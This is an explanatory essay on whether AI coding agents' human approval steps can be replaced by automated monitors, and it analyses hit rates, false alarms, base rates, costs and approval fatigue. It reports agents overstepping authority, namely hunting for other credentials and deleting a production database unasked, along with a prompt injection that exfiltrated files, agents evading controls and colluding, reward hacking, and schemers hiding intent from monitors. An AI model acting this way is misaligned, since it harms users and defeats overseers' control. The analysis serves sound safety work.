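# When is it justified to remove human approval steps from AI agent actions?

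## What an approval step is and what it is meant to do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop: it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. An action is a single step that the agent proposes to execute, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), a file edit, a payment or a message. Some actions do irreversible damage, so developers built in approval steps, where the agent waits for a person to allow or refuse an action.

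In 2026 the makers of the main coding agents began to remove the person from the approval step. Anthropic released "auto mode" for Claude Code in March, OpenAI released "Auto-review" for Codex in April, and Amazon added "Approve for me" to Kiro in November. In all three products a second AI model judges proposed actions in the user's place. The makers give much the same reason, that users approve nearly every request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they see, and *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports the same share for Amazon's agent. These users may no longer be reading the requests. Whether that justifies removing the approval step depends on what the step was for, and it had more than one purpose.

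### From a request to a prompt

Suppose a programmer types "clean up my old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a code project. Programmers open one for each new feature and often forget to delete it. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, while others are on a shared server where colleagues may still be using them. It is unclear from the request which kind the programmer means, or how old a branch must be to count as old.

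The agent starts by listing the branches. Listing changes nothing, so it normally runs without approval. The agent then selects the branches whose names fit some pattern and writes a command to delete them from the shared server. The program pauses and shows the command to the programmer for approval. A programmer who reads it may notice that it points at the server or covers a colleague's branch, but one who doesn't will approve it without noticing either.

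Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a case from the company's own work. An agent asked to "clean up old branches" listed the remote branches, built a pattern match and issued a delete.

Two other safeguards could have prevented the deletion. An automated monitor is a model, run separately from the agent, that judges a proposed action and can block it before it executes. Anthropic explains that auto mode's monitor should block this deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent's actions can reach when they run. It involves no judgement, whereas an approval step has a person decide whether an action runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex runs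 with network access off by default, so a deletion command cannot reach the server unless someone allows it to run outside the sandbox.

None of this makes the deletion harmful in itself. An action is harmful here if someone should stop it because it exceeds what the user authorised or would cause damage the user would not accept. If the programmer had written "delete all my merged branches on the server", the same command would have been fine. A list of dangerous commands is therefore not enough to identify harmful actions.

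### The available arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a person approves each action an agent takes. Claude Code launched this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the old default, which required approval for every file write and shell command. This prevents users from starting a long task and walking away.

A person can also approve a whole type of action in advance by setting a standing rule. A user might let an agent read a calendar freely but require a prompt before it sends an invitation. OpenAI's (2026) rules for its own staff let Codex view proposed code changes without asking but require approval for unfamiliar network addresses. The person who sets a rule, however, has not seen the actions it will cover. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside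 OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". That rule allows almost everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

Under plan approval, the agent researches the task and writes out what it intends to do, and the person edits, accepts or rejects the whole plan before the agent changes anything. This shifts the person's attention from individual steps to the overall strategy, but doesn't determine how the later steps are checked. When the person accepts a plan in Claude Code, they can choose to check each edit by hand or leave the checks to the monitor.

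Agents that leave approval to a monitor differ in which actions the monitor reviews and when the user is asked instead. Claude Code sends its monitor most actions other than reading and editing files within the project, and it goes back to asking the user after the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Codex sends its monitor only the actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Kiro's monitor can allow an action, block it, or refer it to the user when it cannot decide.

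Finally, an agent can run with no check. Claude Code's setting for this is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", and Anthropic's current documentation advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the host machine. The same documentation describes a mode for unattended work in which Claude Code blocks any action that would otherwise have needed a prompt. Removing the person can therefore restrict what an agent does as well as expand it.

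### Why an agent proposes a harmful action

Anthropic's March article sorts the causes into four categories. One is overreach, where an agent trying to complete a task goes beyond what the user asked for. In one incident, a login failed partway through a job, and the agent began to search configuration files for other credentials that might work. The search was sensible problem-solving with no hostile purpose, but it went beyond what the user had authorised.

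An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges a fact. For example, a user of a shared computing cluster said "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, to turn it from the user's task to the attacker's. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case, disclosed by an outside party, involving Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key that the attacker controlled. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list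 of permitted destinations.

The last cause is that the agent has a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. In July OpenAI connected misbehaviour by its own models to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It called the episode a "warning shot" in which agents had worked around technical controls, collaborated through unapproved channels and taken dangerous actions that no human had directed. Among the causes, OpenAI listed agents adopting goals from one another. It also listed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks. Both are closer to overreach, so the causes are not sharply distinct.

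To spot overreach, an approver needs to know what the user authorised, and to spot a mistake, they need to know who owns the job or what else depends on the database. An injected instruction may be noticeable because the action it causes is unrelated to the task. An agent that hides its purpose is harder to catch, since it can make a request that looks benign or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it. For that reason, Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection from scheming, meaning strategic concealment by the model. A person who sees only the benign-looking request has the same difficulty.

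### Three jobs in one click

Catching errors is the most obvious job of an approval step, and the one makers measure when they compare people with monitors. But errors include more than dangerous commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command, while 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Asked where they wanted an agent to pause and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. These answers are self-reported, the sample was not designed to be representative, and the findings concern intervention in general as well as approval prompts. Still, they suggest that developers want to steer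 the agent at least as much as guard against it, which a test built only from dangerous commands would miss.

Approval also conveys the user's consent. When the programmer answers the prompt about the branches, they establish for the first time whether the server copies should be deleted. A monitor can only look for signs of consent in what the user has already written, which often contains little evidence of it. Anthropic explains that to lift a block in auto mode, a user must name both the action and the particular thing that makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers one action. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) does not lift the block, because the user has not named the branch. By that standard, "clean up my old branches" is not consent to a mass deletion.

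A user can consent to an action without understanding what it does. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a check that compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for had no mismatch to detect.

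The last purpose of an approval step is to establish who is responsible. A click leaves a record of who allowed what, and Codex can log approval decisions for an organisation's security team. When users skip individual approvals, makers sometimes ask for a general one instead. For example, the first time a user turns off Claude Code's checks, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever follows.

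In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, without anyone approving the action. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent, running in the editor Cursor, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. Instead of asking for help, it deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, which erased the database and its backups. The crisis lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway let a single API call erase a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens had broad permissions. If an employee had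 approved the deletion, it would have been easier to assign blame, though not obviously fairer.

Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that oversight requires adequate knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of its actions, meaningful control and timely intervention. When users lack these, it argues, the agent's builders and deployers should share the burden. Anthropic reached a related view when it designed Cowork, whose typical user cannot be expected to judge a shell command that finds and deletes files. If such a user approves the command anyway, the click records consent and assigns responsibility but does not catch errors. A monitor may stop a bad deletion, but it cannot consent on the user's behalf or answer for the result. Evidence that a monitor catches more errors than people do therefore bears on only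 one purpose of an approval step, and not on consent or responsibility.

### The case for removal

Laid out in full, the argument for removing a human approval step needs six premises.

1. People who face real volumes of requests stop few of the harmful actions among them. Otherwise removal gives up a working safeguard.
2. A monitor does better on the same actions, once the comparison includes false alarms (harmless actions that it stops) and costs such as delay and computing.
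3. The monitor's misses are not the ones people would have caught, and they do not strike many users at once. A better average is little comfort if the monitor lets through what any attentive person would refuse, or if one blind spot exposes every customer on the same day.
4. Users and organisations secure consent and responsibility by other means, since a monitor supplies neither.
5. The worst remaining error is bounded. Backups, sandboxes and narrow permissions have to hold the damage to something the user can survive, because even a very rare miss can wipe out a company's data.
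6. The evidence carries over to new models, tasks and attackers. Tests describe the agents and attacks of the day on which someone ran them, and both change within months.

Anthropic's public case for making auto mode the default rests mainly on comparing human reviewers with the monitor, which is the subject of premises 1 and 2. The company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which suggests that the comparison doesn't settle every case.

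Approval steps can also be removed for only some actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Codex with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The monitor examines the other 720, approving 713 and rejecting 7. The agent finds a safer route after 4 of the rejections and stops to ask the user after the other 3. Giri and Raina report that in Amazon's internal trial of Kiro, standing rules settled about 70% of actions and the monitor reviewed the rest, passing about 2% of those to the user, or roughly 6 human decisions per 1,000 actions. Some requests bypass the monitor by design. When Codex operates applications on a user's computer, OpenAI still sends the approval request for each application straight to the user.

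A programmer could divide the branch task in the same way. The agent would list branches freely, a monitor would review local deletions, and the programmer would decide on deletions from the shared server. The six premises then have to hold only for the actions that lose their approval step, and they can hold for one kind of action but not another.

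## Hit rates, false alarms, base rates and costs

Premises 1 and 2 of the case for removal compare people with monitors, and a fair comparison has to score both in the same way. An approver, human or automated, either stops an action or lets it run, and the action is either harmful or harmless. That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Approver stops it | Approver lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | hit | miss |
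| Harmless action | false alarm | correct approval |

The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of harmful actions. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless actions. The rates of the other two outcomes are 1 − H and 1 − F.

Neither rate alone shows how well an approver distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones. An approver that refuses everything has a hit rate of 100%, but its false alarm rate is also 100% and the agent can do no work. One that approves everything has no false alarms and no hits. One that refuses 5% of actions at random has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 5%, so the useful measure is how far the first exceeds the second. A maker's claim that its monitor blocks 95% of dangerous commands means little unless the maker also reports how often the monitor blocks ordinary work. Overall accuracy is no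 better as a measure, because when one action in a thousand is harmful, an approver that never refuses anything is right 99.9% of the time.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose one approver has H = 60% and F = 2%, and another has H = 88% and F = 12%. The second catches more harmful actions but also rejects more harmless ones. It could be better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or it could just be more inclined to reject any action.

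Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Psychologists first used it to study how well people detect faint signals such as tones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in medical diagnosis, lie detection, jury decisions and factory inspection. To apply the theory to approval, we assume that each action arouses some level of suspicion in the approver. Harmful actions arouse more suspicion on average than harmless ones, but the levels overlap, because deleting a temporary folder can look alarming and a data leak can look like a routine backup. The approver refuses an action when suspicion exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

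On a graph, the levels of suspicion form two bell curves, one for harmless actions and one, further to the right, for harmful ones. The criterion is a vertical line. H is the share of the harmful curve to the right of the line, and F is the share of the harmless curve to the right of it. Moving the line left raises both rates.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. To calculate it from H and F we need the function z, which converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For instance, z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Most spreadsheets have this function built in. The two formulas are:

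d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the approver can't tell harmful from harmless actions at all. The second quantity, c, is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The approver is reluctant to refuse when c is positive and refuses readily when c is negative. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses these meanings.

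Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 test actions, 50 of them harmful. The approver stops 30 of the harmful actions and 19 of the 950 harmless ones, so H = 30/50 = 60% and F = 19/950 = 2%. Since z(0.60) = 0.253 and z(0.02) = −2.054, d′ = 0.253 + 2.054 = 2.31 and c = −½(0.253 − 2.054) = 0.90. This approver distinguishes harmful from harmless actions fairly well but refuses only when strongly suspicious.

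If the same approver became more or less suspicious while d′ stayed at 2.31, the rates would change as follows:

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 95% | 26% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 0.4% |

Plotting H against F for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The two approvers at the start of this discussion lie on the same curve, so neither is better at recognising harm. Approvers move along the curve by changing how suspicious an action must seem before they refuse it. They need something more to reach a higher curve, such as more information about the action or a better understanding of it.

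Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed and not because they have become worse at seeing faults. Remedies for a changed criterion would not work if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined. Similarly, a user who has got used to clicking "allow" needs different help from one who never understood the command.

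Sensitivity is independent of the criterion only if the curves for harmful and harmless actions are both normal and equally wide, and a single pair of rates can't show whether they are. A person who only clicks "allow" or "deny" supplies just one pair. If a monitor gives each action a numerical score, a tester can try many thresholds and plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each one. The area under the resulting curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 95% for a d′ of 2.31.

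Perfect scores also cause a problem, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is to subtract half an item, so a monitor that stops all 50 harmful actions in a test gets H = 49.5/50 = 99%. This makes z(H) finite, but estimating the monitor's true hit rate more precisely requires more trials.

Sensitivity also depends on the test. Any approver will have a high d′ if the harmful actions are obvious and the harmless ones are routine. We therefore can't tell whether a person or a monitor is better by comparing their d′ on different sets of commands.

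### When harmful actions are rare

H and F don't depend on how common harmful actions are, but the share of blocks that are correct does. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful (a base rate π of 0.1%). A monitor checks them with H = 83% and F = 0.4%, the rates Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026. It blocks about 8 of the 10 harmful actions and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one block in six is correct.

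With one harmful action among the 10,000, the monitor still stops about 40 harmless ones, and on average it stops 0.83 harmful ones. Now about one block in 49 is right, although the monitor is exactly as good as before. The general formula is:

share of blocks that are right = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

People who search computer logs for break-ins have long faced this problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office whose machines produce a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

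The hit rate made much less difference. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the better false-alarm rate reduced the share of alarms that were real only from 66% to 58%. The same is true of the monitor in the example. Catching all 10 harmful actions would raise the share of its blocks that are correct from 17% to 20%, while cutting its false alarms by 90% instead would raise it to 68%.

Axelsson worried that a security officer who receives the alarms would learn to ignore them. In auto mode, the agent receives the block instead, and Anthropic counts a false alarm as a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. Five wrong blocks in six may be quite tolerable when each leads only to a retry. The same error rate becomes a problem again when a monitor passes suspicious actions to the user, because most of what the user sees is harmless.

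When harmful actions are rare, nearly all the actions a monitor lets through will be harmless, even if the monitor is poor. In the first example, about 9,952 actions run and fewer than two are harmful. Without a monitor, all 10,000 would run and 10 would be harmful. In either case, an organisation could report that at least 99.9% of the actions that ran were harmless.

### What an approval rate can show

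When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it argued that an approval rate of 97% suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. The rate depends on the same three quantities:

approval rate = 1 − πH − (1 − π)F

If 0.1% of actions are harmful, a flawless approver approves 99.9% of them. The monitor in the example approves 99.5%. Two users who each review the 10,000 actions could both approve 97% of them and still have very different hit rates. One reads every request and stops all 10 harmful actions, a hit rate of 100%, but also refuses 290 harmless ones out of caution. The other refuses 300 requests at random and can expect to stop 0.3 of the 10 harmful actions, an expected hit rate of 3%.

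Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review, OpenAI's monitor for Codex, approved about 99% of requests in ordinary internal use and refused 90.3% of the overreach cases they had constructed to test it. Its approval rate alone would make it look less attentive than Claude Code's users.

To support its reading, Anthropic adds that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users do refuse things, but attentive users would also reject plans more often than permission requests, because a safe plan can still be unwelcome, for instance if the user prefers a different design.

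We can learn somewhat more from how the same reviewers' approval rates change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who review pull requests (code changes submitted for approval) from AI agents. Among reviewers who had handled work from more than one agent, approval rates rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. They fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but that estimate is based on only ten pairs of reviewer and agent. The similar rises for three agents suggest a change in the reviewers rather than an improvement in one agent. But all three agents could have improved at once, in which case reviewers would be right to approve more.

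The direct way to measure a hit rate is to show people actions known to be harmful and count how many they refuse. Anthropic also did this, in a study where paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. That result is far better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

### Putting a price on errors

Two approvers on different curves, or with different running costs, need a common unit. Suppose we pick one proposed action at random. With probability π it is harmful, the approver misses it with probability 1 − H, and the damage averages C_miss. With probability 1 − π it is harmless, the approver stops it with probability F, and the unnecessary block costs C_block in delay, retries or interruption. Reviewing the action costs c_review whether or not anything is wrong with it. Adding these together gives the expected loss per action:

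L = π(1 − H)·C_miss + (1 − π)·F·C_block + c_review

A monitor should replace a person when its L is lower. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the condition:

π(H_person − H_monitor)·C_miss + (1 − π)(F_monitor − F_person)·C_block < c_person − c_monitor

The left side is the extra damage from misses plus the extra cost of false alarms, and either term can be negative. The right side is the saving on review. If the monitor has a higher hit rate, a lower false-alarm rate and a lower running cost than human review, it is the better choice whatever the base rate and the cost of each error. Otherwise, the choice depends on the size of these terms.

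The table below compares three invented approvers against having no review. In this example, one action in a thousand is harmful and an unnecessary block costs $1. All amounts are in dollars.

| Approver | H | F | Review cost | Loss per action if a miss costs 500 | Loss per action if a miss costs 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 50.00 |
| Hurried person | 40% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 30.21 |
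| Careful person | 95% | 1% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Monitor | 83% | 0.4% | 0.002 | 0.09 | 8.51 |

When a miss costs 500 dollars, the monitor is by far the cheapest option, and review by a hurried person costs slightly more than no review. The careful person catches the most harmful actions, but their attention costs a dollar per action, while the damage to be prevented averages only 50 cents. When a miss costs 50,000 dollars, the careful person is the cheapest option. The monitor and the careful person cost the same when a miss costs about 8,400 dollars, or about 84,000 dollars if harmful actions are ten times rarer. Replacing the person with the same monitor can therefore be justified for deleting a local file but not for changing a live database.

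The careful person belongs in this comparison only if the user would read that carefully. If the user would read like the hurried person, the monitor has the better figure in both columns.

Medicine has a similar rule for deciding when a test is worth doing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the result can change the decision. For approvals, an action whose probability of harm is below the lower threshold may as well run unreviewed, and a fixed rule should forbid an action above the upper threshold.

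If a miss costs 500 dollars, review with the monitor in the table is worthwhile when between about 1 in 70,000 and 1 in 86 actions of a given type are harmful. At lower rates, false alarms and computation cost more than the harm prevented. At higher rates, the monitor's misses cost more than refusing all actions of that type would.

C_block is hard to set in practice because false alarms also affect whether people keep using the check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give a related expression for OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which comments on code and leaves the decision to the author. A comment is worth making if the probability that it is correct times the cost it saves exceeds the human effort of verifying it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. They accepted a somewhat lower hit rate in return for fewer false alarms,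 reasoning that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool. A check that has been switched off catches nothing, so setting it to flag more can increase the total number of misses if users respond by turning it off.

### Keeping the risk estimate apart from the costs

The same costs determine what to do with a single action whose risk the approver has estimated. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful. Allowing it has an expected cost of p·C_miss, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_block. Allowing is cheaper when:

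p < C_block / (C_miss + C_block)

This is the Bayes threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the approver should allow any action with a risk below 50%. If wrongly allowing an action is ten times as bad as wrongly stopping one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. At twenty to one, it is just under 5%. Changing this ratio moves the threshold but should not change p, because the action is just as dangerous as before.

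Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI code reviewers keep their estimate of a patch's probability of failure separate from the cost of a mistake in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. For each of 360 reported issues in Python projects, they chose one patch (a proposed code change) that had passed the project's tests and one that had failed. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex, which together gave 15,792 responses. In the main comparison, each reviewer judged 400 of the patches twice, each time giving a probability of failure and a decision. The two prompts contained the same code and the same warning or all-clear from another model, and differed only in two lines that gave the cost of wrongly accepting a patch and the resulting threshold. One prompt made wrongly accepting a patch as costly as wrongly rejecting one,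 and the other made it ten times as costly.

The reviewers' probabilities moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the patches had not changed. Some of this was noise, since a model's answers vary even when the prompt is identical. Excluding noise, the shift was about 4 to 7 points for three of the reviewers and uncertain for DeepSeek. When the other model had given the all-clear, Mistral repeated the exact threshold printed in the prompt as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, and it rejected the patch each time.

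The effect on decisions was large. Kudum and colleagues set a penalty of 10 for accepting a failing patch and 1 for rejecting a passing one, so rejecting both patches for an issue incurred a penalty of exactly 1. Under the ten-to-one prompt, the reviewers incurred penalties of between 1.37 and 3.74 per issue, and all of them did worse than a rule that rejects everything. GPT-5.5 in Codex did worst, though it gave the most accurate probabilities when the prompt mentioned no penalties. To incur a penalty of 3.74 per issue, it must have accepted at least 27% of the failing patches.

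Failure to apply the threshold doesn't explain this, because three of the four reviewers acted on their own stated probabilities in 88% to 98% of cases. Kudum and colleagues then used ordinary code to apply the 9% threshold to the probabilities the reviewers had given under equal costs. The losses fell to between 1.00 and 1.13.

They also built a pipeline that asks the reviewer to estimate the risk without mentioning costs, combines the answer with the other model's score, and sets the threshold in code. At equal costs, it accepted 58% to 68% of patches and had losses of 0.69 to 0.85 per issue. At a cost ratio of ten to one, it accepted none, so it did no better than the rule that rejects everything.

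The pipeline keeps the costs from distorting the estimate, but it can't make up for weak sensitivity. The other model raised its warning on 54.5% of failing test patches and 35% of passing ones, a d′ of only 0.5 by the formula above. With estimates that weak, and half of all patches failing, the pipeline could not safely put any patch's chance of failure below 9%. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan) treats greater accuracy and a better choice of threshold as two separate ways to improve a yes-or-no decision, and only the second was available here.

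The losses in this study don't transfer directly to agent actions. Half of the patches failed because Kudum and colleagues selected them that way, whereas harmful actions are rare. The reviewers could not run the code, and failing a test differs from exceeding what a user authorised. The cost line and the threshold line also changed together, so the experiment can't show which one changed the estimates. Anyone who builds a monitor can still use the method by changing only the stated costs and checking whether the monitor's risk estimates change.

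*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports more basic failures in six small open models. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. In another test, Yamin and colleagues left out one or both error costs, which makes the correct action impossible to determine. Without reasoning or extra training, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. A monitor that has to block "risky" actions without any indication of the error costs also lacks the information it needs, and has to assume those costs.

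Anthropic's monitor is designed to combine the estimate of whether an action is harmful with the policy on when to block it. According to Anthropic's March article, the monitor's fast first check is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no. That may work well, but an organisation that weighs false alarms and misses differently can't adjust a threshold afterwards, so it has to rewrite the instructions and test the monitor again.

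### Where the average misleads

Expected loss counts a thousand losses of 1,000 dollars the same as one loss of a million. The two may be equal for a large company, but a small one may not survive the million-dollar loss, and it can't use the time it saved on other approvals to recover a destroyed database. Premise 5 therefore limits the worst remaining error, regardless of the average loss.

Rare disasters also make the average cost of a miss hard to measure. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 misses cost $100 and one costs $1 million. The true average is about $1,100. A team that investigates 100 misses has about a 90% chance of finding only $100 misses, and would then set C_miss at $100, about one eleventh of the true average. Trębacz and colleagues had a similar problem when they evaluated Auto-review. OpenAI's ordinary traffic contained too few possibly dangerous situations, so they tested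 safety on constructed cases. Such cases help measure the hit rate, but not how often disasters occur in real use.

A single hit rate can hide the same danger. Suppose that 99 of 100 harmful actions are easy to repair and one is catastrophic. One monitor stops 83 of the repairable actions and the catastrophic one, while another stops 84 of the repairable actions but misses the catastrophic one. Both have H = 84%. Calculating the loss separately for each level of severity and then adding the results accounts for this difference. Anthropic collected the kind of data needed for this calculation when it graded harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible change to the user's own workspace, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.

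The formula also doesn't specify whose costs count. Inside Anthropic, auto mode blocked an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software). Deletions were also queued that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Much of the loss would have fallen on whoever was running those jobs, and the person using the agent might have lost very little.

Every criterion implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary block. The invented approver with d′ = 2.31 and c = 0.90 starts to refuse at a level of suspicion that a harmful action is about 8 times as likely to arouse as a harmless one. If one action in a thousand is harmful, an action at that level has about a 0.8% chance of being harmful. An approver who allows everything below 0.8% is acting as if a miss were about 125 times as bad as an unnecessary block. Herzog (2016),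 in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, points out that medical decision makers are often unaware of the ratio their thresholds imply, and that it may not match the values of the people affected.

The programmer who asked an agent to clean up old branches may face this conflict. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost the programmer 50 dollars of work and a colleague 2,000, and stopping to check costs 1 dollar. If only the programmer's loss counts, the deletion is worth allowing when the chance that it is wrong is below about 2%. If the colleague's loss counts too, the threshold drops to about 0.05%. At a risk of 1%, approving the deletion makes sense for the programmer but is a bad decision for the team. A monitor that learned its criterion from that programmer's past approvals would make the same mistake.

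## How human approval changes as requests multiply

The first premise of the case for removal is that people stop few harmful requests when they face as many requests as they do in practice. A programmer who gets three requests a day may well read them all, but Anthropic writes that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Usage data, surveys and laboratory experiments suggest that people review less well as requests pile up. This evidence points to several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

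### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic initially reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 its figure was 97%. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without examining them after seeing many similar ones, would produce such a rise, but so would a better agent that proposes fewer objectionable actions, or a change in the mix of users who still see the prompts.

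Settings are better evidence, because a user who changes them has chosen not to be asked. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% allowed every shell command outright, but another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of those sessions may run in isolated environments where little can go wrong, but in the others, nothing checks the agent's actions unless there is a monitor.

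Some developers also say they have become less careful about approving requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect this figure is too low because it is self-reported. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

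In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about three-quarters of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Such selective checking is a sensible way to handle hundreds of harmless requests only if people reliably spot the exceptions. Yet 36% often approve access to the internet or outside tools without close review, and 21% do the same for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files.

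Of those developers, 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share is 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, so reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make them more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

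### Four causes of declining attention

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them the same security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and fell further after that. Habituation also carries over between dialogs. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog resembled an ordinary software licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it. More than half answered in under eight seconds, too fast to have read it. A coding agent's approval prompts look much alike whether they concern a temporary folder or a live database.

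Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for an occasional signal, declines with time on the task. In the classic experiment, Mackworth's *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), observers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped a double step, which happened about once in 150 steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. This result applies only loosely to approvals because, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a screening image stays until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so a tired user won't miss its appearance but may fail to read it.

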